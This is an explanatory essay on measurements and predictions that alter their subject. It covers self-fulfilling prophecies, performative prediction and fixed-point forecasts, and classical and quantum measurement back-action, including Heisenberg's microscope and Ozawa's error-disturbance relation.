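# Measuring and predicting systems that react to the measurement or the prediction

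## How a belief becomes one of the causes of what it describes

In many ordinary cases, measuring or predicting something changes it. A cold thermometer cools the water it measures, and a published forecast that a bank will fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money. The act of finding out, or the belief that results, is then one of the causes of what the belief is about. Measurement and prediction are usually assumed to have no significant effect on their subject, and much of science and statistics relies on this assumption. It holds for a comet, whose orbit does not change when an astronomer predicts its position.

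Several disciplines have studied this under different names. Physicists study back-action, the change a measurement causes in the system measured. Sociologists study self-fulfilling prophecies, and machine-learning researchers study performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the distribution of the outcomes it is meant to predict. The mechanisms differ considerably, but all depend on observers being part of the world they observe.

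### An observer inside the world

An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it models, so its beliefs are states of that world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the idea with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller, and he can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy is inside the "game" she plays, which is real life.

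Most theories of rational action describe Alexei. The best known is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, which considers every environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run AIXI, so it could not exist inside any of the environments it considers. Emmy differs from AIXI in four connected ways: she has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about herself and change herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

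Two of these matter most here. Emmy has no fixed boundary, so she cannot assume that she affects the world only through her deliberate actions. She is also smaller than her world, so she cannot store a complete model of it, which would presumably include a complete account of what her own beliefs will cause.

### What a belief is made of

If beliefs are states of the world, something has to make one physical state a belief *about* another. *The View from Within* (Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves, 2026) explains how this happens in a toy universe of classical particles. The observer is a physical system, and its record is the value of one of its variables, such as the position of a pointer. The record carries information about an object only if the two are correlated, and only a physical interaction between them can correlate them.

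So what the observer knows depends on more than the record. Suppose an interaction shifts a pointer by an amount equal to a particle's position. An observer who knows the pointer started at 0 and now reads 3 can infer that the particle was at 3. But if the pointer could have started anywhere, a reading of 3 fits every possible position, and the observer learns nothing. Gonda and colleagues therefore assume the observer has background knowledge of the interaction and the possible starting states, which need not be part of the record.

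Models of agents also distinguish a physical state from its meaning. In *A Minimal Active Inference Agent* (2015), the agent has an internal "brain", and a theorist interprets each brain state as encoding a probabilistic belief about the world. This interpretation does not affect the physical dynamics. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) treats a belief as the set of environment states that the agent has not ruled out. It counts an interpretation as consistent only if each new belief includes every state that correct reasoning would leave open, given the previous belief, the action taken and the sensor value received. The new belief may also include states that correct reasoning would rule out.

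On this account, a belief is an ordinary physical state that stands in the right relation to something else. Like any physical state, it has effects.

### Three routes from knowing to the known

The interaction that records a measurement also disturbs the object being measured. Gonda and colleagues use one map from the starting states of the object and apparatus to the observer's record, and another from those same states to the object's final state. The disturbance is the same whether or not the observer reads the record. How far the observer can correct for it depends on the instrument and on the laws of physics.

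**The agent acts differently because of what it believes.** In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton describes a student so convinced he will fail an examination that he worries instead of studying, and then fails. Nobody else needs to know what the student thinks. Pain relief from a placebo works similarly when it comes from the patient's own expectation of relief, but through a bodily response instead of a deliberate act.

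**Others learn of the belief and react.** Merton's main example is a fictional bank in 1932, solvent and well run, that collapses within days because a rumour of insolvency leads its depositors to withdraw their money. The reaction can also make a forecast wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, contrast a video platform with a traffic service. When the platform's model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the platform displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When the traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to that road and fill it.

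Only the agent's own conduct and the reactions of others depend on the *content* of the belief. To tell which kind of influence is at work, one can imagine changing what the agent believes while leaving the physical process of measurement alone. A thermometer would still cool the water, but a student who now expected to pass would open his books. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) includes the same test in his definition of the phenomenon, which requires that the outcome would have been different if the belief had been different.

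Merton thought that this kind of influence was peculiar to human affairs, and offered Halley's comet as a contrast. That seems right as far as it goes, but the comet is unaffected by forecasts mainly because no one who reads them can move it, and less because of the nature of comets.

The two content-dependent routes are also harder to separate in practice than in theory. In Biggs's account of a bank run, the first depositor believes the bank is insolvent and withdraws, the second comes to believe it *because* of the first withdrawal, and so on down the queue. No one has to announce the belief, because acting on it may make it public. Economists since the 1950s have called a prediction "private" when it cannot affect events, but secrecy is not enough to make it private in this sense. The anxious student told no one his forecast, and it still affected the outcome.

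### The reaction function

A reaction function, f, describes influence that runs through the content of a belief or prediction. If someone believes or announces that an event has probability p, f(p) is the probability that the event then has. For a comet, f is flat, because no announcement changes the probability.

Take an invented case. A town is raising money for a new bridge, and a local forecaster publishes the probability that the appeal will reach its target. People give more readily to an appeal that looks likely to succeed, so that

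f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

If the forecaster says nothing, the townspeople put the chance at 0.2 and give accordingly, which makes the true chance 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The forecaster works this out correctly and publishes 0.4. The townspeople now believe 0.4 instead of 0.2, so they give more. This raises the true chance to 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 and makes the published forecast too low.

Publishing a corrected forecast halves the error but does not eliminate it. Announcing 0.5 makes the probability 0.55, and announcing 0.55 makes it 0.575. The only forecast that stays correct after publication is 0.6, the solution of p = 0.3 + 0.5p. A forecast with f(p) = p is called *self-consistent*, or a *fixed point* of f. Economists showed in 1954 that every continuous reaction function on the interval from 0 to 1 has at least one fixed point.

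The bridge example has the form f(p) = p\* + α(p − p\*), which Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) use for the simulations in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. Here p\* is the fixed point, and the slope α measures how strongly the forecast moves the event. In the bridge example, p\* is 0.6 and α is 0.5. A forecast is *self-fulfilling* if raising it makes the event more likely (α > 0) and *self-defeating* if raising it makes the event less likely (α < 0). Suppose the event is a traffic jam and drivers avoid a road when they expect one, with f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p. The fixed point is again 0.6, but the errors on either side of it are quite different from those in the bridge example.

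| Announced probability | Bridge appeal succeeds, f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p | Traffic jam occurs, f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

When the announced forecast is too low, the true value ends up between the forecast and 0.6 for the bridge, but above 0.6 for the traffic jam.

Real reaction functions can be curved, so the slope can vary. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI system that forecasts a bank run, with a curved f that has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Each of these forecasts would be correct if published, although they give very different probabilities of a run. The slope at 0.6 is about 1.2, so a small error there grows. For example, announcing 0.7 makes the probability about 0.72, which is even further from 0.6. At 0.1 and 0.9 the slope is below 1, so small errors shrink.

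### "True once announced" and Merton's narrower sense

Oesterheld and colleagues call any fixed point "self-fulfilling". This broad usage can mislead, since the traffic forecast of 0.6 is a fixed point of a self-defeating process. "Self-consistent" is the safer term for a forecast that is true once announced.

Merton meant something narrower. His self-fulfilling prophecy begins as a *false* belief, which provokes behaviour that makes it true. The bank was sound and would have survived for years without the rumour. Afterwards the person who spread the rumour can point to the closed doors as proof of having been right all along, and this is the part that troubled Merton most. He applied the idea chiefly to racial discrimination in America. White unionists kept Black workers out of unions on the ground that they were strikebreakers, and exclusion left many of those workers with little but strikebreaking.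 (For the opposite case, a prophecy that defeats itself, Merton's term was "suicidal prophecy".)

Biggs refines the definition in two ways. First, he requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand the causal order, thinking their belief reflects a fact when the belief produced that fact. British drivers keep to the left because they expect other drivers to do so, but they know this is a convention, so it does not count. Second, he replaces "false" with "false or arbitrary", because in some cases no clear fact exists against which to judge the initial belief. When police attack an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, it is hard to say whether the crowd was "really" peaceable beforehand, but easier to say that the evening would have been peaceful if the police had shown restraint.

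The fixed-point condition requires only that the forecast match the world after publication. The forecaster who publishes 0.6 for the bridge appeal satisfies it, has made no mistake, and may have explained the whole mechanism to the readers. Someone who starts a panic with a rumour and ruins a sound bank may satisfy it too.

### One's own report as evidence and as an intervention

The definition of f is ambiguous between two probabilities that can be very different. "The probability of the event, given that the forecaster announces p" might mean the probability an onlooker should assign to the event after seeing the announcement, or the probability the event would have if the forecaster were to announce p.

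Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, give a minimal example. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with equal chances. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a program learns a statistical model from recordings of the expert. The program then has to choose a box itself, without the expert's knowledge. It picks box 1 at random and consults its model:

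P(prize | box 1 opened) = 1  
P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

The first line treats the choice as evidence. In the recordings, whoever opened box 1 found the prize there, so the program becomes certain of success whichever box it picks. The second line treats the choice as an intervention, where "do" marks a value that the agent sets rather than observes. A random pick reveals nothing about where the prize was, so the correct probability of success is one half. Ortega and colleagues call the first inference a delusion, and they see the same fault in a language model that writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu and then treats its own sentence as evidence that they are.

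Intervening on a choice removes the inference from the choice to its usual causes but keeps the choice's effects. If someone fills the boxes *after* the choice and always puts the prize in the chosen one, then P(prize | do(open box 1)) is also 1. To compute this probability, one has to know whether the boxes were filled before or after the choice.

A reaction function needs the same treatment. Suppose that in past appeals the bridge forecaster published 0.9 only after hearing privately of a large donation, and that nine in ten of those appeals succeeded. On the evidential reading, 0.9 looks self-consistent. But if the forecaster publishes 0.9 this year without such a donation, the formula gives a success probability of 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.75. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) similarly stipulates that if an oracle AI, a system meant only to answer questions,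 models its answer as the product of its own parameters, it should treat that answer as set from outside when it works out what would follow.

Not everyone accepts that an agent should always disregard what its own choices reveal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions as well as everything else. For such agents, an action can be good evidence about the world. If two copies of one program each have to decide whether to cooperate, either copy's choice is an excellent guide to the other's. The prize-or-frog program goes wrong because it lacks the knowledge that linked the expert's choice to the prize, whereas the link between the two copies still holds when they choose. Evidential decision theorists think an agent should act on such correlations, while causal decision theorists think it should count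 only what its act causes, and the dispute is unresolved. The interventional reading is still the right one for working out what publishing a given number would do.

Working out f is also different from choosing p for the sake of what f(p) will be. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases its design for a non-agentic AI system on this distinction. The system may forecast the effects of its own answers, as long as it does not select answers to bring those effects about. Both activities require values of f for announcements the forecaster will never make. An embedded agent cannot get these simply by conditioning on its own behaviour because, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, an agent certain that it will not take some action has to divide by zero to compute what would follow if it did. Heitzig avoids this problem by assuming that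 the oracle already has an estimate for every possible answer.

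## Measuring a classical system that the instrument disturbs

A cold thermometer cools the water it measures. Experimenters usually correct for this by working out how the instrument and the sample interact, noting the instrument's initial state, and subtracting its effect from the reading. This works so well in practice that most physicists assume it could always work in classical mechanics, at least in principle. Recent work that treats observers as mechanical systems shows what that assumption depends on.

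### Subtracting the instrument's effect

A thermometer with a heat capacity of 2 J/K needs 2 joules of heat to warm by one degree. Suppose it is at 20 °C when a chemist puts it into a sample that has a heat capacity of 40 J/K and a temperature of 60 °C. Heat flows from the sample to the thermometer until both have the same temperature, T. If no heat escapes, the sample loses as much as the thermometer gains:

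40(60 − T) = 2(T − 20)

This gives T ≈ 58.1 °C, which is what the thermometer shows. This is the sample's current temperature, 1.9 degrees lower than before the measurement. To recover the earlier temperature, the chemist adds back the lost heat. The thermometer warmed by 38.1 degrees, so it took 76.2 joules from the sample. Losing that heat cooled the sample by 76.2/40 = 1.9 degrees, so its original temperature was 58.1 + 1.9 = 60.0 °C.

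Electrical measurements need a similar correction. A voltmeter draws a small current from the circuit, which lowers the voltage it measures. This effect is called loading. LibreTexts' *Voltmeter Impact on Measured Circuit* compares loading to using a tyre gauge that needs so much air to work that it deflates the tyre. If the meter has an internal resistance of 200 kΩ and the source has a resistance of 1 kΩ, the meter shows 200/201 of the undisturbed voltage, about 0.5% too low. Multiplying the reading by 201/200 removes the error.

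A correction based on wrong numbers gives a wrong result. If the chemist assumed the thermometer was at 20 °C when it was at 25 °C, the corrected result is 60.25 °C. UKAS's *M3003 The expression of uncertainty and confidence in measurement* (2023), a guide from the United Kingdom's accreditation body for laboratories, makes the same point about instruments that drift between calibrations. A laboratory can predict the drift and correct for it, but the prediction will be imperfect, so the corrected value still has some uncertainty.

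A wrong correction can still give a plausible reading. Suppose the sample's heat capacity is really 20 J/K, but the chemist still assumes 40. The corrected reading is then 58.2 °C. A second thermometer with twice the heat capacity would give a corrected reading of 56.7 °C in an identical sample. If the chemist's model were right, the two corrected readings would agree. Using instruments that disturb the sample by different amounts is a good general test of a correction, because an error in the correction grows with the size of the disturbance.

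### A pointer that kicks the object

The chemist does not know how each atom in the thermometer is moving, but this hardly matters for measuring a temperature, because the energy balance requires only two heat capacities and a starting temperature. It matters a great deal to an observer who wants an object's complete mechanical state, meaning both its position and its momentum (mass times velocity).

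Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves (2024), in *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws*, work through the simplest case, a pointer that measures the position of a single particle. The pointer is a particle too, with a position and a momentum of its own. The interaction changes two of the four quantities:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Object's position | x | x |
| Object's momentum | p | p − P |
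| Pointer's position | X | X + x |
| Pointer's momentum | P | P |

As before, an observer can infer x from the pointer's final position only if they know X. The object's momentum decreases by P, the pointer's momentum, and this change is the back-action.

The Poisson bracket explains why a better design cannot remove this kick. The bracket {a, b} describes how two quantities are linked in the laws of motion. It is 1 for a particle's position and its own momentum (−1 in the reverse order), and 0 for two positions, two momenta, or any two quantities that belong to different particles. Classical motion is *symplectic*, which means that it can change the quantities themselves but always preserves these relations.

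Now suppose that the pointer could record x without kicking the object. Afterwards the pointer's position would be X + x and the object's momentum would still be p, with the bracket

{X + x, p} = {X, p} + {x, p} = 0 + 1 = 1.

But these quantities belong to different particles, so their bracket has to be 0. With the kick it is:

{X + x, p − P} = {x, p} − {X, P} = 1 − 1 = 0.

So the laws that let the pointer respond to the object's position also make the object respond to the pointer's momentum.

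An observer who knows P can correct for the kick, just as the chemist corrects for the thermometer's starting temperature. An observer who knows only the average value of P can subtract that average, but the object's momentum will still vary from run to run. Not knowing P therefore adds noise, whereas a wrong starting temperature shifts the chemist's result in one direction. Repeating the measurement does not reveal how large the kick was in any one run.

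### Measuring both quantities in turn

Fankhauser and colleagues examine whether measuring the momentum first and the position second, with a separate pointer for each, gets around this. In the momentum measurement, the first pointer shifts by the object's momentum, and the object's *position* shifts by the pointer's momentum. The second pointer then measures position as in the table above.

Suppose the object starts at position 3 with momentum 5, in suitable units. Both pointers start at 0. The first has momentum 4 and the second has momentum 1, but the observer knows neither pointer's momentum.

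| | Object's position | Object's momentum | First pointer reads | Second pointer reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first measurement | 7 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| After the second measurement | 7 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

The observer's two readings, 5 and 7, together give the object's exact state between the two measurements. However, the observer cannot tell where the object was at the start, because the first pointer moved it by an unknown amount, or what its momentum is now, because the second pointer changed its momentum by an unknown amount.

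Measuring the first pointer's momentum beforehand, with a third pointer, reveals that it is 4 but also shifts the first pointer's position by the third pointer's unknown momentum. The first pointer then no longer starts at 0, so its reading no longer gives the object's momentum. A fourth pointer could measure the third one, with the same result. Fankhauser and colleagues conclude that adding pointers in this way never yields reliable knowledge.

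### The nomic toy theory

Fankhauser and colleagues turn these examples into a general result. They call their framework *nomic toy theory* because it emphasizes the lawlike interaction between observer and object. The theory's world consists of classical particles, and every change is a linear symplectic transformation, possibly with a constant shift. This world is deterministic, and every quantity in it has a definite value at all times.

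This theory defines an observer by its *manifest variable* and its *ready state*. The manifest variable is the part of the observer's own state that carries its record, such as the positions of its pointers. It covers exactly half of the observer's variables, because the momenta of the pointers are not part of the record. The ready state is what can be assumed about the apparatus before the measurement. The pointers have a known starting position, but their momenta could be anything.

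By the theorem, such an observer can learn a set of quantities together if and only if the Poisson bracket of every pair in the set is zero. For a single particle, it can learn the position, the momentum, or one combination such as their sum, but never two independent quantities. For two particles, it can learn the distance between them, x₁ − x₂, together with their total momentum, p₁ + p₂, since {x₁ − x₂, p₁ + p₂} = 1 − 1 = 0. It cannot also learn either particle's own position or momentum. With any number of particles, the observer can learn at most half of the independent variables.

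The following argument proves that the observer can learn nothing else. The positions of any two pointers have a bracket of zero, and this must remain true after the interaction. Each final pointer position is the sum of a contribution from the object and a contribution from the starting state of the apparatus. A usable record cannot depend on the unknown starting momenta, so the apparatus contributes only starting positions, which have zero brackets with one another. The object's contributions, which are what the observer learns, must therefore also have zero brackets with one another.

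An observer who already knows the object's momentum can get around this limit by measuring its position, which completes the earlier state. Fankhauser and colleagues accept this, but argue that the observer must have gained that knowledge through an earlier interaction, which the analysis should include. In the two-pointer example, including it restores the limit. This seems a fair reply if the aim is to find out what an observer can learn from scratch. It is less relevant to a laboratory, where experimenters nearly always know something about both the instrument and the object before they begin.

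### Spekkens' knowledge-balance principle

The physicist Robert Spekkens had already built a theory that assumes the same limit. *In defense of the epistemic view of quantum states* sets out this assumption as the knowledge-balance principle. When an observer knows as much about a system as anyone can, the amount they know about its actual state must equal the amount they don't know.

The simplest system has four possible states, labeled 1 to 4. Two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the state, for example "Is it 1 or 2?" and "Is it 1 or 3?" Under the principle, an observer can know the answer to only one of them at any time. With N such systems there are 2N questions, and the observer can know the answers to at most N.

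The principle holds only if measurement disturbs the system. *Revisiting consistency conditions for quantum states of systems on closed timelike curves* (2010) points out that an observer whose measurements left the state unchanged could break the principle by asking one question and then the other. In Spekkens' theory, learning the second answer has to make the first one out of date.

In *Quasi-quantization* (2014), Spekkens bases the restriction for particles with positions and momenta on the symplectic structure of classical mechanics and calls it "classical complementarity". Linear quantities can be known together only if their Poisson bracket vanishes. Adding this one restriction to a classical statistical theory reproduces a significant part of quantum theory. Spekkens postulates the same rule that Fankhauser and colleagues derive from a model of how an observer gets information. Their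 derivation replaces his postulate with two other assumptions, that the observer records only half of its own state and that the apparatus starts in a half-known state.

### What changes with the observer's resources

Fankhauser and colleagues believed that an observer with direct access to its *whole* state would escape the limit. In their 2026 sequel, Gonda and colleagues show that this depends on what the observer is trying to learn. They distinguish three tasks:

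- **Retrodiction** means learning the state of the object before the interaction.
- **Prediction** means learning its state afterwards.
- **Repeatable measurement** means learning something about the earlier state that is still true afterwards, so that a second observer who makes the same measurement gets the same answer.

The thermometer's raw reading of 58.1 °C is the sample's temperature after the measurement, and the corrected figure of 60.0 °C is its temperature before. A second identical thermometer, also starting at 20 °C, would read 56.3 °C, which corrects to 58.1 °C, so the measurement is not repeatable in this sense.

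Gonda and colleagues also vary how much of the observer's own state carries the record (nothing, half or all of it) and how much is fixed about the apparatus at the start (again nothing, half or all). That makes 27 cases. An observer with no record learns nothing in any of them. The other 18 look like this, where "half" means that the observer can learn only quantities whose brackets vanish:

| Starting state of the apparatus | Record | Retrodiction | Prediction | Repeatable measurement |
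|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Half of own state | Half | Nothing | Nothing |
| Unknown | Whole state | Everything | Nothing | Nothing |
| Half known | Half of own state | Half | Half | Half |
| Half known | Whole state | Everything | Everything | Half |
| Fully known | Half of own state | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| Fully known | Whole state | Everything | Everything | Everything |

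The fourth row contains the result that Gonda and colleagues consider most important. The two pointers from before illustrate it. Suppose the observer can now see the pointers' momenta, 4 and 1, as well as their positions, although only the positions were fixed at the start. The second pointer reads 7, so the object began at 7 − 4 = 3. The first pointer reads 5, so the object's momentum is now 5 − 1 = 4. The observer knows the complete state both before and after the measurement.

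This observer cannot leave the object as it was. The object began at position 3 with momentum 5 and ended at position 7 with momentum 4, so a second observer with another pair of pointers would get different answers. Gonda and colleagues prove that no other interaction does better. If the apparatus starts in a half-known state, an observer can repeatably measure only quantities whose Poisson brackets with each other are zero, even if its record is its entire state.

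The paper's abstract is a little too broad in stating that an observer with a complete record and partial initial information "can learn at most half the object's variables". The theorem holds only for repeatable measurements, and the paper's tables show no such limit for retrodiction or prediction taken separately. For observers with a complete record, the knowledge-balance principle therefore limits what they can measure without disturbing it.

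In the last two rows, the limit disappears. If the observer knows that both pointers start at 0 with zero momentum, neither pointer disturbs the object, and the readings give its position and momentum directly. Recording only half of its own state then doesn't stop the observer from learning the object's full state. But the observer needs at least twice as many particles as the object, because storing one particle's position and momentum takes two pointer positions.

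### Why prediction is harder than retrodiction

The first two rows show the difference most clearly. An observer who knows nothing about the apparatus's starting state can still learn about the object's past state, by using an interaction that swaps the states of the two. The apparatus then holds the object's old state, and the observer can read as much of it as the observer's record allows. But the object now has the apparatus's old state, which the observer knows nothing about.

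For retrodiction, it is enough that the observer's record contains the information, even if the interaction wipes it from the object. Prediction requires the record to match the object's current state, so the record and the object must both contain the information at the same time. Gonda and colleagues compare this requirement to broadcasting.

Broadcasting is impossible if the apparatus could have started in any state. Every combined starting state of object and apparatus is then possible, and because the dynamics are reversible, so is every combined final state. Any record can therefore occur with any final state of the object, so reading the record rules out none of those states. This argument applies to any physical theory with reversible dynamics, not just the toy theory.

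Disturbance can even help with prediction. An interaction may push the object and the record in a correlated way, so that the record shows exactly where the object has ended up. With a half-known apparatus and a complete record, the observer then knows the object's final state perfectly, but still cannot reliably produce a particular state.

### Does the limit survive outside the toy theory?

Linear transformations describe some classical systems, such as free particles and ideal springs, but not the gravitational pull between two planets. Gonda and colleagues point out that linear maps also describe small deviations around any classical motion, so their results apply locally to more realistic systems. This does not prove that the same classification holds for large disturbances in a nonlinear system.

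*Measurement, information, and disturbance in Hamiltonian mechanics* (Theurel, 2021) provides some evidence that the basic trade-off is more general. In this paper, the object can be any system that obeys the standard equations of classical mechanics. The apparatus has a pointer that sits in an energy well and exchanges heat with its surroundings at a temperature T. Once the pointer has settled, its position and momentum are close to zero, apart from thermal jitter. The pointer then interacts briefly with the object, at a strength the experimenter can choose.

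A stronger interaction moves the pointer further for a given value of the measured quantity, so the jitter in its starting position matters less and the measurement is more precise. But it also magnifies the effect of the jitter in the pointer's momentum, which makes the disturbance to the object more uncertain. The strength cancels when the two uncertainties are multiplied together:

(uncertainty of the measurement) × (uncertainty of the disturbance) = k_B T / Ω

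Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy, and Ω is the angular frequency at which the pointer would oscillate in its well. The formula has the same form as the Heisenberg uncertainty relation in quantum mechanics.

For a pointer at room temperature (300 K) in a well with a frequency of 1 kHz, the product is about 6.6 × 10⁻²⁵ joule-seconds. If the pointer measures the position of a one-gram object to within a nanometre, the object's velocity becomes uncertain by less than a trillionth of a metre per second, which is too little to notice. For a microscopic bead with a mass of 10⁻¹⁵ kg, the same measurement makes the velocity uncertain by about 0.7 metres per second. This dependence on mass partly explains why the issue rarely comes up with ordinary laboratory objects.

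Theurel argues that a perfectly known starting state is impossible in principle, because the third law of thermodynamics does not allow anyone to cool an apparatus to absolute zero. The last two rows of the table are therefore idealisations. However, his bound has no fixed minimum within classical physics, because a colder pointer or a stiffer well makes it smaller. The division into "half" and "everything" comes from assuming that each variable of the apparatus is either exactly known or completely unknown. In a real experiment, knowledge of the apparatus is somewhere in between, and the disturbance that the experimenter cannot subtract shrinks gradually as knowledge of the starting state improves. Theurel also argues that no variation on his design would do better, but he only examines some modifications and does not prove this for every possible instrument.

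Limited initial information matters more to these results than linearity does, and it is harder to justify. In 2024, Fankhauser and colleagues argued that an observer can see its own pointer, so it can wait until the pointer is at 0 before it begins. The 2026 paper withdraws this argument. The pointer might almost never be at 0 and, more seriously, the theory may not allow an interaction that switches on only when the pointer is at 0.

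No process inside the toy theory can turn an unknown starting state into a known one, so the information has to come from somewhere else. Theurel's cold surroundings would provide it, but those surroundings would need explaining too. Gonda and colleagues suggest that it may come from the orderly state in which the universe began, and that living things draw on it through steady sources of usable energy such as sunlight. They leave the question largely open. Until someone answers it, what an observer learns from a measurement holds only if the instrument started in the state the observer assumed.

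## Measuring a quantum system, where the disturbance cannot all be subtracted

In classical mechanics, an observer who knows the exact initial state of the apparatus can subtract the disturbance it causes. In quantum mechanics, no preparation gives the apparatus's pointer both an exact position and an exact momentum, so part of the disturbance to the measured object stays unknown even with perfect equipment.

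### Heisenberg's microscope

Werner Heisenberg introduced the idea in 1927 with a thought experiment in which an observer locates an electron by bouncing light off it under a microscope. A microscope cannot resolve details much smaller than the wavelength of its light, λ, so the position has an error of about λ. The light consists of photons with momentum h/λ, where h is Planck's constant, and a photon that bounces off the electron transfers an unpredictable share of its momentum. A shorter wavelength reduces the position error but increases the momentum disturbance. Their product is about λ × h/λ = h at any wavelength.

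According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Uncertainty Principle*, quantum mechanics does not allow what classical mechanics assumes, that all quantities, including an electron's position and momentum, have exact values at the same time. Fankhauser and colleagues make the same point about the microscope, noting that if the electron had no definite momentum before the measurement, there was no value for the photon to change. Niels Bohr attributed the uncertainty to the fact that the experimental arrangements for measuring position and momentum exclude each other, rather than to the photon's disturbance. Heisenberg later partly conceded this.

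The kick is also hard to define. It should be the momentum after the measurement minus the momentum before, but in quantum theory these two quantities are generally incompatible. *Proof of Heisenberg's error-disturbance relation* (Busch, Lahti and Werner, 2013) concludes that the difference makes no sense for an individual electron. Experimenters can instead compare the distribution of many momentum readings with the microscope and without it.

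In the double-slit experiment, particles pass through two slits and build up a pattern of fringes on a screen. If enough light falls on the slits to show which one each particle used, the fringes disappear, which reveals the disturbance. This can happen without a hard push. *Heisenberg's Microscope*, on the reference site Information Philosopher, describes experiments by Gerhard Rempe in which marking heavy rubidium atoms by exciting them destroyed the fringes, although a photon can have only a tiny fraction of an atom's momentum.

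### Three claims under one name

People use "the uncertainty principle" for at least three claims. The best established is about preparation. However carefully a source prepares its particles, the standard deviations of their position and momentum satisfy

σ(Q) σ(P) ≥ ħ/2,

where ħ is h/2π. To test this, an experimenter measures the position of some particles from the source and the momentum of others. No particle undergoes both measurements, so the relation says nothing directly about disturbance. For any other pair of quantities A and B, the bound is ½|⟨[A, B]⟩|, half the size of the average of their commutator, AB − BA. The commutator plays the role that the Poisson bracket plays in classical mechanics.

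Another claim, known as "no information without disturbance", is qualitative. Suppose a sender transmits photons with either horizontal or vertical polarisation. A device can sort them without changing any. But if the sender sometimes uses the two diagonal polarisations instead, the same device gives a random result for a diagonal photon and leaves it horizontally or vertically polarised. A later test for diagonal polarisation gives the wrong result half the time. No device can reveal anything about which of the four polarisations a photon has without altering some of the photons. Quantum cryptography relies on this because an eavesdropper's measurements cause errors that the sender and receiver can find.

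The remaining claim, which Heisenberg's microscope illustrates, is a quantitative trade-off between the error of a measurement and the disturbance it causes. For a simple pointer, it follows from the preparation relation. As in the classical case, the measurement reduces the object's momentum by P, the pointer's momentum. For the reading to be precise, the pointer's starting position must have a small spread, σ. By the preparation relation, the pointer's momentum then has a spread of at least ħ/(2σ), so the measurement makes the object's momentum uncertain by at least that much. Cooling the pointer cannot reduce the spread below this limit, because ħ/2 does not depend on temperature.

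### What Ozawa and his critics mean by error

Physicists disagree about whether a similar product limits every possible measurement. The answer depends on how they define error and disturbance.

Ozawa (2003), in *Universally valid reformulation of the Heisenberg uncertainty principle on noise and disturbance*, defines both for a particular state of the object. The error ε(A) is the root-mean-square difference between what the apparatus records and the quantity A before the measurement. The disturbance η(B) is the root-mean-square change in B. With these definitions he proves that

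ε(A)η(B) + ε(A)σ(B) + σ(A)η(B) ≥ ½|⟨[A, B]⟩|.

Heisenberg's product of error and disturbance is only the first term, and it can be zero. A position measurement with no error must still disturb the momentum by at least ħ/(2σ(Q)), but this minimum is finite, and it is small if the object's position was very uncertain beforehand. The product relation still holds if the error and disturbance come entirely from the apparatus, as they do with the simple pointer.

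Two experiments in 2012 tested these formulas. Erhart, Sponar and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental demonstration of a universally valid error-disturbance uncertainty relation in spin-measurements*, sent neutrons from a research reactor in Vienna through two devices in succession. The neutrons started with their spin along z. The first device was supposed to measure the spin along x, but the experimenters deliberately turned its axis towards y by an angle φ. The second device measured the spin along y, to show how much the first had disturbed it. In units where each spin component is +1 or −1, theory predicts an error of 2 sin(φ/2), a disturbance of √2 cos φ and a bound of 1:

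| Angle φ | Error | Disturbance | Heisenberg's product | Ozawa's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 40° | 0.68 | 1.08 | 0.74 | 2.51 |
| 90° | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

The data agreed well with the predictions. The product was below 1 at every angle, and Ozawa's sum was above 1.

Rozema, Darabi and colleagues (2012), in *Violation of Heisenberg's Measurement-Disturbance Relationship by Weak Measurements*, measured the polarisation of photons, making a weak measurement before the main one. A weak measurement disturbs a photon only slightly and reveals little about it, but averages over many photons show how the main measurement changed them. Theirs was not infinitely weak, which helped to lower the bound on the product of error and disturbance from its ideal value of 1 to 0.80 ± 0.02. The product fell below even this reduced bound at every setting. Inoue and Ozawa (2020),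 in *Violation of Heisenberg's error-disturbance relation by Stern-Gerlach measurements*, found that data from the 1922 Stern–Gerlach experiment also violate the product relation.

Busch, Lahti and Werner define error as a property of the *device*, like a specification that a manufacturer might advertise. A testing laboratory feeds the device particles whose position it already knows almost exactly. The error is the worst root-mean-square deviation of the readings from the known positions. For the disturbance, the laboratory sends in particles with a known momentum, lets the device measure their position, and then measures how far their momentum is from the known value. With these worst-case figures,

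ΔQ ΔP ≥ ħ/2.

Busch and colleagues begin their proof with devices that treat all positions and momenta alike. Such a device adds random noise to both readings. The noise has the same spreads as the position and momentum of some possible quantum state, so it obeys the preparation relation. They then show that averaging can turn any other device into one of this kind without increasing its errors.

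The inequality applies to any attempt to correct the momentum afterwards, even one that uses detailed knowledge of how the device works. This gives a precise meaning to Heisenberg's phrase "uncontrollable momentum disturbance".

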